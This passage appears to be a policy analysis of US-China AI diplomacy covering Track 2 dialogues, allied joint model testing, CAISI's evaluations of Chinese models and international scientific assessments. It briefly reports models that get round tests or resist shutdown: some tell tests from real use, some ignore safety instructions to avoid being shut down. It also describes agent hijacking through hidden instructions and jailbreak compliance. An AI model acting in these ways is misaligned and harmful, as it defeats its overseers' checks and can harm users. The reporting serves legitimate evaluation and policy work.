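Edelman takes part in a less public Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense who led the American team, said at an event transcribed by Brookings (2025) that the dialogue has run since October 2019. China Daily reported that the two teams had met 11 times by early 2025, in third countries or, during the pandemic, online. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the dialogue, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024).

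The teams keep roughly the same members from meeting to meeting and discuss what limits each country would set on military and security uses of AI. In August 2024 they published a glossary of AI terms, one of their main public products. The glossary is not binding, but it is useful because the Chinese word for "safety" also means "security".

Edelman described the dialogue as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". He said its main value to governments is that they can deny any connection with the results. Experts can explore an idea that would embarrass an official who raised it, and either government can then adopt part of it or reject it. Officials also lack the time for long discussions and detailed studies. Ryan Hass of Brookings added that progress was "very jagged", with several meetings that seemed to achieve nothing followed by a sudden advance.

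Hass called the official Geneva talks of 2024 "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different expectations of the agenda, the same mistake the organisers of the 1958 conference had made. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had by then been meeting for more than four years, but their understanding of each other's concerns evidently did not reach the people planning the official talks, or did not influence them enough.

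Other unofficial talks cover subjects that officials avoid. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations held its eighth dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund in Beijing in October 2025. Former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry spoke off the record. The committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists semiconductors among the subjects on the agenda. American negotiators, by contrast, kept controls on AI chips out of the official talks in September 2026.

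### National academies

Academies have played a smaller part in the AI dialogues than the American and Soviet academies did in the arms control talks of the 1980s. The London dialogue met at the Royal Society, but the Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative organised it. Zhang, a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed the first three statements, took part as individuals.

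The US academies have also given expert advice on a subject close to that of the London statement. The National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* announces a rapid study which found that advances in AI will probably favour attackers at first, by reducing the time, skill and effort an attack requires. The study recommends stronger security practices and better sharing of threat information. Although it is not diplomacy, it gives American officials a domestic source for a view that Chinese scientists have also signed on to.

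### Which ideas reached governments

During the test-ban talks, an unofficial proposal by scientists became part of the official negotiations. At a Pugwash conference in London in 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic seismographs, or "black boxes", that could operate inside a country without foreign staff. The Soviet government soon said it would consider them, and then proposed sites. Richards and Zavales report that the two governments discussed locations and exchanged data on background noise. The plan failed because the Soviet Union would accept only three stations and the United States wanted at least seven.

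The AI dialogues' influence on governments is less clearly documented. Zhang, one of the conveners, said in Venice that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as "a critical and credible source of references" for their policies, but he gave no example. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecoms agency ITU, also says that Track 2 statements have informed official negotiations.

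"Early warning thresholds" were a topic for discussion in Venice in September 2024, and five months later the phrase appeared, along with "red lines", in the launch document of China's AI safety network. Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, the best-known people behind the network, had signed the Venice statement. The Venice dialogue may well have helped them develop the idea, but the network represents Chinese experts and does not set government policy.

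Other similarities are weaker evidence. Xi Jinping said in Washington in September 2026 that AI "must be kept under human control" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). That sounds like the scientists' statements, but an advisory body that Xue chaired for China's science ministry had used nearly the same words in 2021, before the dialogues began. The idea is more likely to have reached Xi through Xue's advice at home than through anything Xue signed abroad.

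The incident channel that the two governments agreed on alongside the SI Dialogue resembles the incident reporting that the Venice statement proposed two years earlier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also adopted the London statement's central concern, non-state actors with powerful AI, within a month of the London meeting. The scientists may have influenced him, but the alarm over Mythos is enough to explain both the channel and his concern.

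These talks may have influenced one company. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, and his company joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul two months later. Zhipu may have joined for its own reasons, but Zhang had already discussed the subject with foreign scientists.

### Objections and replies

Chinese participants are not fully independent of their government. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister, and two people from CAICT, a state-backed research institute, signed the Shanghai statement. American participants, including Kahl and Edelman, have government ties too, but they can criticise their president in public without much risk. For getting ideas to Chinese leaders, though, people those leaders trust are more useful than dissidents. The London statement suggests that Chinese scientists do more than repeat official views.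 It says delaying a risky release is particularly important for models anyone can download, although Chinese officials have championed open release and Chinese companies depend on it.

Another complaint, made in an article in China-US Focus, is that most people in Track 2 talks on AI come from foreign policy and the military, so the discussion neglects technical questions. This is a fair criticism of some security dialogues, but not of IDAIS, where computer scientists take the lead. The two kinds of meeting would probably benefit from sharing more participants.

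Signing a statement is also easy, since none of the five IDAIS texts obliges signatories to do anything, including enforce the red lines they endorse. The later statements are at least specific enough to be proved wrong. If people with few resources do not acquire state-level hacking abilities by the spring of 2027, the London signatories will have damaged their credibility with the officials they want to persuade.

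Unofficial participants cannot commit a government, and Hass says he has heard scepticism about Track 2 in and out of office. Edelman accepts this limitation and claims only that such talks can give officials better ideas than they would otherwise have. Kyle Chan of Brookings, speaking at the same October event as Lewis, said official talks matter because they show approval "from the top in China". Without that approval, Chinese agencies have little reason to act on what their scientists propose.

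A more serious worry is that the talks could do harm. *Topics for track IIs*, from the American think tank IAPS, warns that participants might spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems, or reveal how advanced their country's systems are. It recommends choosing topics that avoid both risks. For instance, participants could safely discuss how to word an incident warning, but not the prompts that got a model to write a working cyberattack.

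## Joint model testing among allied agencies

On the second day of the Bletchley Park summit, the governments that met without China promised to cooperate on testing frontier models. Ministers needed engineers to keep that promise. The testing agencies became diplomatic actors mainly by working out with foreign colleagues how to run tests, and they have done this almost entirely among allies.

### From two institutes to a network

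Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes at the summit in November 2023, with Britain turning an existing taskforce into UK AISI. In April 2024 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, the British science secretary, signed an agreement for the two agencies to develop tests together and run at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model. Later that year the agencies tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before the companies released them. Each agency ran its own tests and compared findings with the other. Neither could compel a company to hand over a model, so the arrangement also depended on the companies' willingness to provide access.

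A wider group met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called its members "technical organisations" and said it built on the statement of intent from the Seoul summit. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya joined although it had signed only the broader ministers' statement in Seoul, not the statement of intent, and had no frontier models of its own.

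A year later the members dropped "safety" from the network's name. After talks in San Diego they became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the British government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) dates the announcement to 8 December 2025. The members described the change as a return to long-term priorities, above all the science of testing. It also suited the Trump administration, which had already removed the word from its own institute's name. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) listed the same ten members as at the launch, including the United States.

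Since then the network has worked mostly on writing down good practice. Before the New Delhi summit in February 2026, it set out its members' points of agreement and disagreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, the network also met in Seoul and issued a best-practice document. These documents are not binding, but an agency with a small staff can use them to adopt methods that larger agencies have already tried.

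### The joint exercises

The network's members have also tested models together.

| Exercise | Presented at | Led by | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | San Francisco, November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | General knowledge, made-up answers, several languages |
| Second | Paris, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Whether safeguards hold in different languages |
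| Third | Vancouver, July 2025 | United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan | Agents: data leaks, fraud, cybersecurity |

The first exercise was a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had published for anyone to download. That choice made the diplomacy easier because each agency could run its own copy without asking a company for access or revealing secrets to a foreign government.

The second exercise examined whether safeguards work in different languages, a problem that no single agency could study well. Developers train and test their safeguards mostly in English, so a model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer the same request in Telugu. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) set out to learn whether test results changed with the language and how well AI judges performed compared with human ones. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and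 South Korea joined the three leaders, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The agencies translated one set of prompts, gave them to two open-weight models, and had both an AI judge and human speakers of each language grade the replies. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has chapters on Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, and Telugu. English was the tenth language. The more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks.

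The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI judge both varied with the language and the type of harm. Two markers could disagree about the same answer. For example, a model asked in Kiswahili for help with a fraud might reply that it cannot help and then describe half the method anyway. A marker who looks for a refusal would pass that answer, while one who looks for usable advice would fail it. If ten answers in a hundred were like this, the two markers' results would differ by ten percentage points on the same answers.

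Translation causes similar problems. A literal translation of an American prompt about a bank cheque may describe something that hardly anyone in the other country uses, so the model's answer is little guide to how it would respond to a real criminal there. The participants concluded that testers should adapt prompts to local circumstances, try out the AI judge's instructions on difficult cases first, and give human markers clearer rules. Other agencies could reuse the guidelines for translators and markers in the report's annexes.

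The third exercise tested AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists the same nine participants as for the second exercise. Singapore led one of the two strands, on leaks of sensitive information and on fraud, and Britain led the other, on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

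Agents are harder to compare than chatbots because a chatbot gives one answer, while an agent may take dozens of steps, and a small early difference, such as a web page that loads slowly, can change what it does next. The participants therefore concentrated on how to run the tests and did not try to rank the models. That was sensible at such an early stage, but a minister would have learned little about which agents were dangerous.

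The United States, whose companies build many of the leading models, was missing from the second and third exercises, though it stayed in the network. The official accounts list nine of the ten members each time and give no reason for its absence. The change of president three weeks before the Paris meeting might explain why it missed the second exercise, but less easily why it missed the third, five months later.

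### Why competent testers get different scores

CAISI's notes on its own work give a useful account of how scores come to differ. On SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known test in which models repair real software, its results tend to be lower than other evaluators'. CAISI (2026) put this down to three likely causes:

- the system prompt, which is the standing instruction a model receives before the task
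- the scaffolding, the software that lets a model run commands and use tools
- the token budget, a limit on how much text the model may process while it works

None of these is a mistake. A model with a larger budget can try more approaches, so it solves more tasks.

Chance can also make agencies' results differ. One of CAISI's cybersecurity tests has 285 challenges. If a model solves half of them, sampling error leaves a margin of about six percentage points on either side. With only 40 challenges, the margin would be about 15 points, and two agencies could easily report different scores by luck alone. NIST argues in its AI 800-3 guidance that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyse their results.

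These details would matter in any agreement that set a limit. Suppose two governments promise to delay the release of any model that solves more than half of a set of hacking tasks. A government that wants to release its own model can test it with a small token budget, record 45%, and truthfully report a score below the limit. The other government, using a larger budget, records 60% and suspects cheating. The agreement therefore has to specify the token budget, tools and scoring method as well as the limit. Seismologists had a similar dispute in 1959 over the Americans' choice of seismograph. The network's exercises give people who have no reason to cheat an easy way to have such arguments in advance.

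However, the participants in these joint tests all wanted to get the methods right. Nobody has shown that the methods would work in the harder case, where each government hopes for a particular result.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration then told the agency to study Chinese frontier models and publish the results. The agency's tasks also include assessing the state of international competition and looking for "malign foreign influence" in rivals' systems.

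The first result, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out on 30 September 2025. It compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI built with universities and other agencies. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks.

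In CAISI's security tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for somebody else. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow these instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords.

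Anyone who uses these models, including people in China, would want to know this. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the study as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", although American AI is also foreign to the other nine members of the network.

In December 2025 CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was China's most capable model at the time of its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The improvement varied by test, however. Kimi K2 scored about 14 points higher than V3.1 on one hacking test and the same on the other, and it beat all three American models in the comparison on one mathematics test. CAISI also found that Kimi K2 agreed with Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese but 7% in English, which suggests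 that its developer mainly wanted to satisfy Chinese rules.

The third evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, was the most careful about method. CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures put it level with models released only about two months earlier. Some of the scores show how both could be reported honestly.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
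|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repair | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Translating programs between languages | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% |

The models score similarly on familiar public tests, partly because scores near 100% leave little room for difference. Their scores differ more on PortBench and the puzzles, whose questions are not public, and on the hacking test, which DeepSeek's report did not include. Developers may have trained their models on material resembling the public tests, and they may also report only the tests on which their models do well.

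To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model *i* gets an ability θ<sub>i</sub> and each task *j* a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>. The chance that the model solves the task is

p<sub>ij</sub> = σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance. Computers then find the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of successes and failures. CAISI published the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, a gap of 460 points, which multiplies the odds by about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

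The result also depends on how CAISI weighted the tests. It counted its five subject areas equally, so among the nine tests it listed, the single hacking test counted as much as the three mathematics tests combined. Counting each test equally would have favoured DeepSeek, whose model did well in mathematics. CAISI's choice is reasonable, since hacking is a greater security concern than olympiad problems, but a Chinese agency could reasonably choose differently. The widest gap in the table, in hacking, is also the least certain, because CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the tasks.

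There is good evidence that CAISI did not rig the comparison. It fixed its list of tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set the model up properly. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests, although its 2025 comparison had found the American model cheaper.

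### CAISI in 2026

CAISI's position in Washington began to weaken around the time of that evaluation. The government hired a director for the agency in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget.

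On 2 June, between those two departures, President Trump signed an order on testing advanced models, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It works in the following way:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the homeland security department's cybersecurity agency develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities.
2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting others, among them the president's science adviser.
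3. Developers may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners.

Developers can decline, and the order rules out compulsory licensing. The order does not name CAISI. The Commerce Department has a consultative role through the director of NIST, but an intelligence agency makes the decision. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the assessments might build on CAISI's work, which covers biological and chemical risks as well as hacking. The administration finished the details in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

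The benchmark's secrecy is a practical problem for the allies because the network is meant to produce methods that all ten members can use. The NSA has long-standing ways to share classified material with British intelligence, but Kenya's and Singapore's testers are unlikely to see the benchmark. The American government now makes its most consequential judgement about a model's hacking ability with a method that most members cannot examine.

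CAISI also stopped publishing. A week after the order, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) cited several people who said the administration had told the agency to end its public reports on leading models. In August, members of Congress began to ask why. Some results could help attackers, which would justify removing certain passages but hardly justifies withholding mathematics scores. Ending the reports is also hard to reconcile with the AI Action Plan's instruction to publish evaluations of Chinese models.

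By October the agency was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month the administration planned to have three of the agency's senior officials report to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others expected the move to bring the agency more prominence and perhaps more money.

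Both views could turn out to be right. Working closely with Kratsios would give testers the access to decision-makers that they have lacked, but it would also give foreign colleagues more reason to wonder whether results had passed through a political office first. There may also be a legal complication, because Congress restricts OSTP's spending on bilateral dealings with China. CAISI's budget comes through Commerce, but lawyers would probably want to settle whether the restriction applies to officials who answer to OSTP's director.

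### Can CAISI be a counterpart to a country whose models it rates?

CAISI is not neutral about Chinese AI. Its instructions treat Chinese developers as adversaries, its minister used its findings to promote American products, and it is the American industry's main contact for testing. Chinese officials can point out that it tests Chinese models without the developers' consent, which it has when it tests American ones. They could add that it counts agreement with the Communist Party's views as a defect, which is a political judgement even if most people outside China would share it.

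Negotiations between rivals have rarely needed neutral experts. The American and Soviet seismologists of 1958 all worked for governments that built nuclear bombs. Each side needed data that it could check for itself. Some of CAISI's work already meets that standard. Anyone can download DeepSeek V4 Pro, run the public tests with the settings CAISI reported, and check whether they get the same scores. But outsiders have to take the PortBench results on trust, because the questions are kept private to stop developers from training on them.

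A body that rates a rival's models can be a credible counterpart if it publishes enough for the rival to repeat its work. The pause in publishing does more diplomatic harm than Lutnick's boasts, which Beijing can ignore as long as it has published scores to check.

Britain has some advantages as a go-between, since UK AISI coordinates the network, has a much larger budget, and belongs to a government that dealt extensively with Chinese officials before Bletchley Park. But Britain is also a close intelligence partner of the United States, so Chinese officials would probably assume that anything they told London would reach Washington.

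### China and the network

The network began in November 2024 without China. It grew out of a statement signed in Seoul by countries that had already held their testing session at Bletchley Park without Chinese participation. At the launch, China had not yet presented CnAISDA, its own network of institutions. It is still unclear whether CnAISDA would qualify, since the network's members are government institutes and "government mandated offices" and no Chinese ministry has publicly taken responsibility for CnAISDA. The membership list had not grown by the end of 2025, and it also lacked India, which hosted a summit in 2026.

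Admitting China to the network would bring limited benefits for testing released models, because most of the leading Chinese ones are open-weight and foreign agencies can already test them. The network has also tested models in Mandarin and Cantonese without a Chinese member. Outsiders cannot see how Chinese institutes test models before release, what they find, or what they do when a result is alarming. The other members would most like to know these things, but membership alone would not oblige China to reveal them, just as it has not obliged the United States to join the exercises.

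The risks of including China in joint testing depend on what is being tested. A shared set of private test questions would lose its value if one member passed it to its companies, which could happen in any country. Tests of hacking or biological knowledge are more dangerous to share, and American officials might leave the group rather than discuss them with China present. Members who can now tell close partners about a failed test would also become more guarded.

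China and the United States also differ on what counts as a good answer. Chinese testers check whether a model produces material that the Chinese government considers harmful, while CAISI checks whether it repeats that government's line. The same reply to a question about Taiwan could pass the Chinese test and fail the American one. A joint exercise would have to leave such questions out, which is easy enough in a test of software repair but much harder in a broad test of "safety".

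An agency outside the network could still take part in a limited exchange. The method of the network's first two exercises would suit this well, because they used models anybody could download. CAISI and a Chinese institute could each choose one open-weight model from its own country, agree on a public science or mathematics test, and fix the prompt, tools and token budget in advance. Each would run both models on its own computers and send the other its scores, and neither would learn anything secret. If the scores differed, the testers would have to find out why, a skill they would need before their governments could rely on any shared limit.

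Agent hijacking would make a good next subject for joint testing. Companies in both countries sell agents, criminals anywhere can attack them, and testers can study the problem in a simulated office with fake passwords. Joint tests on hacking and weapons should wait, though the two sides could compare how they report uncertainty or how they decide whether a result is serious enough to act on. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to analyse data without the owner handing it over. Such tools might eventually let a foreign tester send questions to a closed model and receive only the scores.

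The practical obstacles in late 2026 are mostly American and Chinese rules, not technical problems. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the Chinese institutes best able to take part, is on the US Entity List. CAISI has no permanent director to approve an exchange and has stopped publishing the kind of results an exchange would produce. Singapore has fewer such problems. It has led or co-led all three of the network's exercises and has already worked with the Beijing academy, so it could run the same test with each side and compare the results.

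## Shared scientific assessments: the International AI Safety Report and the United Nations panel

Joint testing shows ten members how particular models behave. A minister who wants to know whether AI could soon help a novice make a pathogen needs a broader review of the research, and most governments have nobody who could write one. Two international efforts now try to provide it. Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the Bletchley Park summit, and the United Nations appointed a panel of 40 experts in February 2026.

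Governments made these shared assessments possible by limiting what they had to agree on. They settled who would write, who could comment and which subjects to cover, and they ruled out policy recommendations. A country that wants strict licensing of AI and one that wants no rules can therefore support the same report without accepting a policy. They only have to agree that somebody should describe the evidence, though by 2026 the United States would no longer endorse even that.

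### How the Safety Report is written

At Bletchley Park, ministers from countries including China backed a "State of the Science" report. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. He had won the Turing Award and already sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, according to *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the UK government's official page on the report's procedures.

The second full edition, Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), went through these steps:

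1. More than 30 writers, led by Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, summarised existing research.
2. Outside specialists commented on early drafts.
3. A combined draft went to an Expert Advisory Panel of government nominees, to a group of senior researchers, and to companies and civil society groups.
4. The writers considered the comments and used the ones they thought appropriate.

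Each government on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report picks one adviser but none of the writers, and the advisers gave "technical feedback only". According to Bengio and colleagues, the writing team had "full discretion" over the content and Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for it, so no government can remove a sentence.

Some governments are represented on the panel by science advisers or staff of science agencies. Angela McLean agreed to represent Britain when the panel began, and Australia's representative for the 2026 edition, Liming Zhu, came from its national science agency, CSIRO, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). Britain has more influence than the other countries. UK AISI and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat, and the British Crown owns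 the report's copyright. A hostile government could call the report a British product, and the best rebuttal is that the writers control the text.

### The editions and their backers

| Edition | Who nominated advisers | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | Safety of advanced AI |
| First full report, January 2025 | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Broad, including bias, privacy, copyright and the environment |
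| Second Key Update, November 2025 | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| Second full report, February 2026 | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | "Emerging risks" from the most capable models |

The project grew quickly. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, 75 experts worked on the interim edition. According to Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, 100 experts worked on a later edition, which involved 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations.

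The International AI Safety Report has had the same rules on disagreement since February 2024. Its writers should say where experts disagree and why, and try to reach consensus among themselves. If they cannot, the report can record the dissenting view. The 2025 edition, for instance, said that some experts considered loss of control implausible and others thought it likely. The 2026 edition added forecasts and scenarios, drawing on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. Its writers thought AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically. That range is honest, but a minister setting a budget would have to prepare for all three outcomes.

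Governments back an edition only by nominating an adviser and letting their country's name appear. They do not sign the findings, and according to the disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, or even of the chair.

### America's absence and China's presence

The 2025 edition named the US Department of Commerce. Bengio confirmed that the United States commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version. The department gave no public reason. It may have disliked the content, but the administration was also leaving other international arrangements at the time, including the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. The advisory panel's membership is consistent with Bengio's account. In November 2025 it had members from 30 countries, according to *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025). Three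 months later the list had 29 names and did not include the United States.

China is on that list, and its nominee was probably Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who is named among the advisory panel members. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, were senior advisers, and a researcher from Concordia AI was one of the writers.

The 2026 edition carried the Chinese government's name but not the American government's. Its 18 industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no leading Chinese developer. American universities supplied many of its writers. The absence of Chinese companies probably matters more for the quality of the science, because developers know things about their own models that they have not published. But for diplomacy the American government's absence matters more, since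 its negotiators can now treat the report as somebody else's document.

### What a minister can do with it

The 2026 findings are directly relevant to the testing agencies' work. Models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies had published or updated plans for managing severe risks, and nearly all of these plans were voluntary.

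Governments were free to ignore all this, and at the New Delhi summit they mostly did. Ashwini Vaishnaw, whose ministry ran the summit, wrote a foreword praising the report's attention to model evaluations and "dangerous capability thresholds". The report came out on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). A week later, the summit declaration, which set no thresholds, was nearly final. The timing alone would have made it hard for the findings to change the text. But Vaishnaw's ministry also saw no contradiction in welcoming the evidence while leaving the policy out of the declaration, since the report was designed to allow that.

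### How the United Nations chose its panel

In the UN's Global Digital Compact of September 2024, world leaders agreed to create a scientific panel on AI. Settling the details took another eleven months. The UN General Assembly adopted the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United States demanded a recorded vote that day on a different resolution, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, but did not request one on the panel. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

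The resolution provides for a panel of 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general recommends candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. He must weigh expertise, geography and gender, and give "due consideration" to governments' nominations. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and its remit excludes military AI.

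More than 2,600 people applied to join the United Nations panel. António Guterres's list of 40 nominees included two Americans and two Chinese. On 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote, and the General Assembly approved the list by 117 to 2.

| Vote | Countries |
|---|---|
| For | 117, including China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia |
| Against | United States, Paraguay |
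| Abstained | Tunisia, Ukraine |

The count does not include the other 72 of the UN's 193 members. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Michael Kratsios makes the same objection to global governance in general, but it applies poorly to a scientific panel that cannot regulate anything and that the resolution forbids to prescribe policy. A stronger objection would be that an agreed account of the dangers leads to pressure for rules. Guterres's own use of the panel in November would give that some support.

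Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. China asked the panel to treat help for developing countries as a "core issue". Britain asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion, all of which the resolution had left open.

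### The first report and the Global Dialogue

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected as co-chairs Bengio and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. On 1 July, it published a preliminary report covering seven areas, from AI science and security to education, jobs and child safety. Ressa warned that on the present path "humanity will fail to realize the gains it promises", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

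Much of the preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is about who can act on the evidence. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The report also says that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that some already break them. In laboratory tests, models have ignored safety instructions so that they would not be shut down.

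The members described the text as "a broad consensus" and said none of them was expected to endorse every point. The experts decided the wording, as in the Safety Report, and no government approved the text.

The panel wrote its report for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was created by the same resolution as the panel. The Dialogue is a yearly event of up to two days at which the panel presents its findings to governments, companies and civil society. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia. GDN Online reported that it was "not intended to forge a treaty". Its formal product is a summary written by the co-chairs. Every government gets the evidence at the same time, which helps small foreign ministries that would otherwise depend on what a larger ally chose to share.

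The panel is due to present its first comprehensive report at the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The co-chairs must also hold consultations in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Diplomats will then argue over the wording of a political text, but the scientists' findings will already be public.

### The climate panel's way: approval line by line

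At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, scientists write long technical chapters and a short summary for policymakers, and government delegates then go through the summary line by line with the scientists present. A sentence stays in only if every delegation accepts it, and the scientists can refuse changes that the chapters do not support.

| | AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
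|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Governments choose advisers, not writers | Secretary-general recommends, General Assembly appoints | Governments and observer organisations nominate, an elected bureau selects |
| Who controls the wording | The writers, with the chair ultimately responsible | The 40 members | Scientists write it, governments approve the summary |
| Line-by-line approval by governments | No | No | Yes, for the summary |
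| Usual interval | About a year, with updates | A year, with briefs | Six to seven years |

Governments find it hard to disown a finding they have approved. If they had approved, word by word, a sentence saying that some models behave differently when they detect a test, an American or Chinese negotiator could not later dismiss the problem as speculation without contradicting their own government. The negotiator can easily dismiss the same sentence in the Safety Report, because their government never agreed to it. Delegates also learn the science by arguing over it, and they return home with a text they have had to defend.

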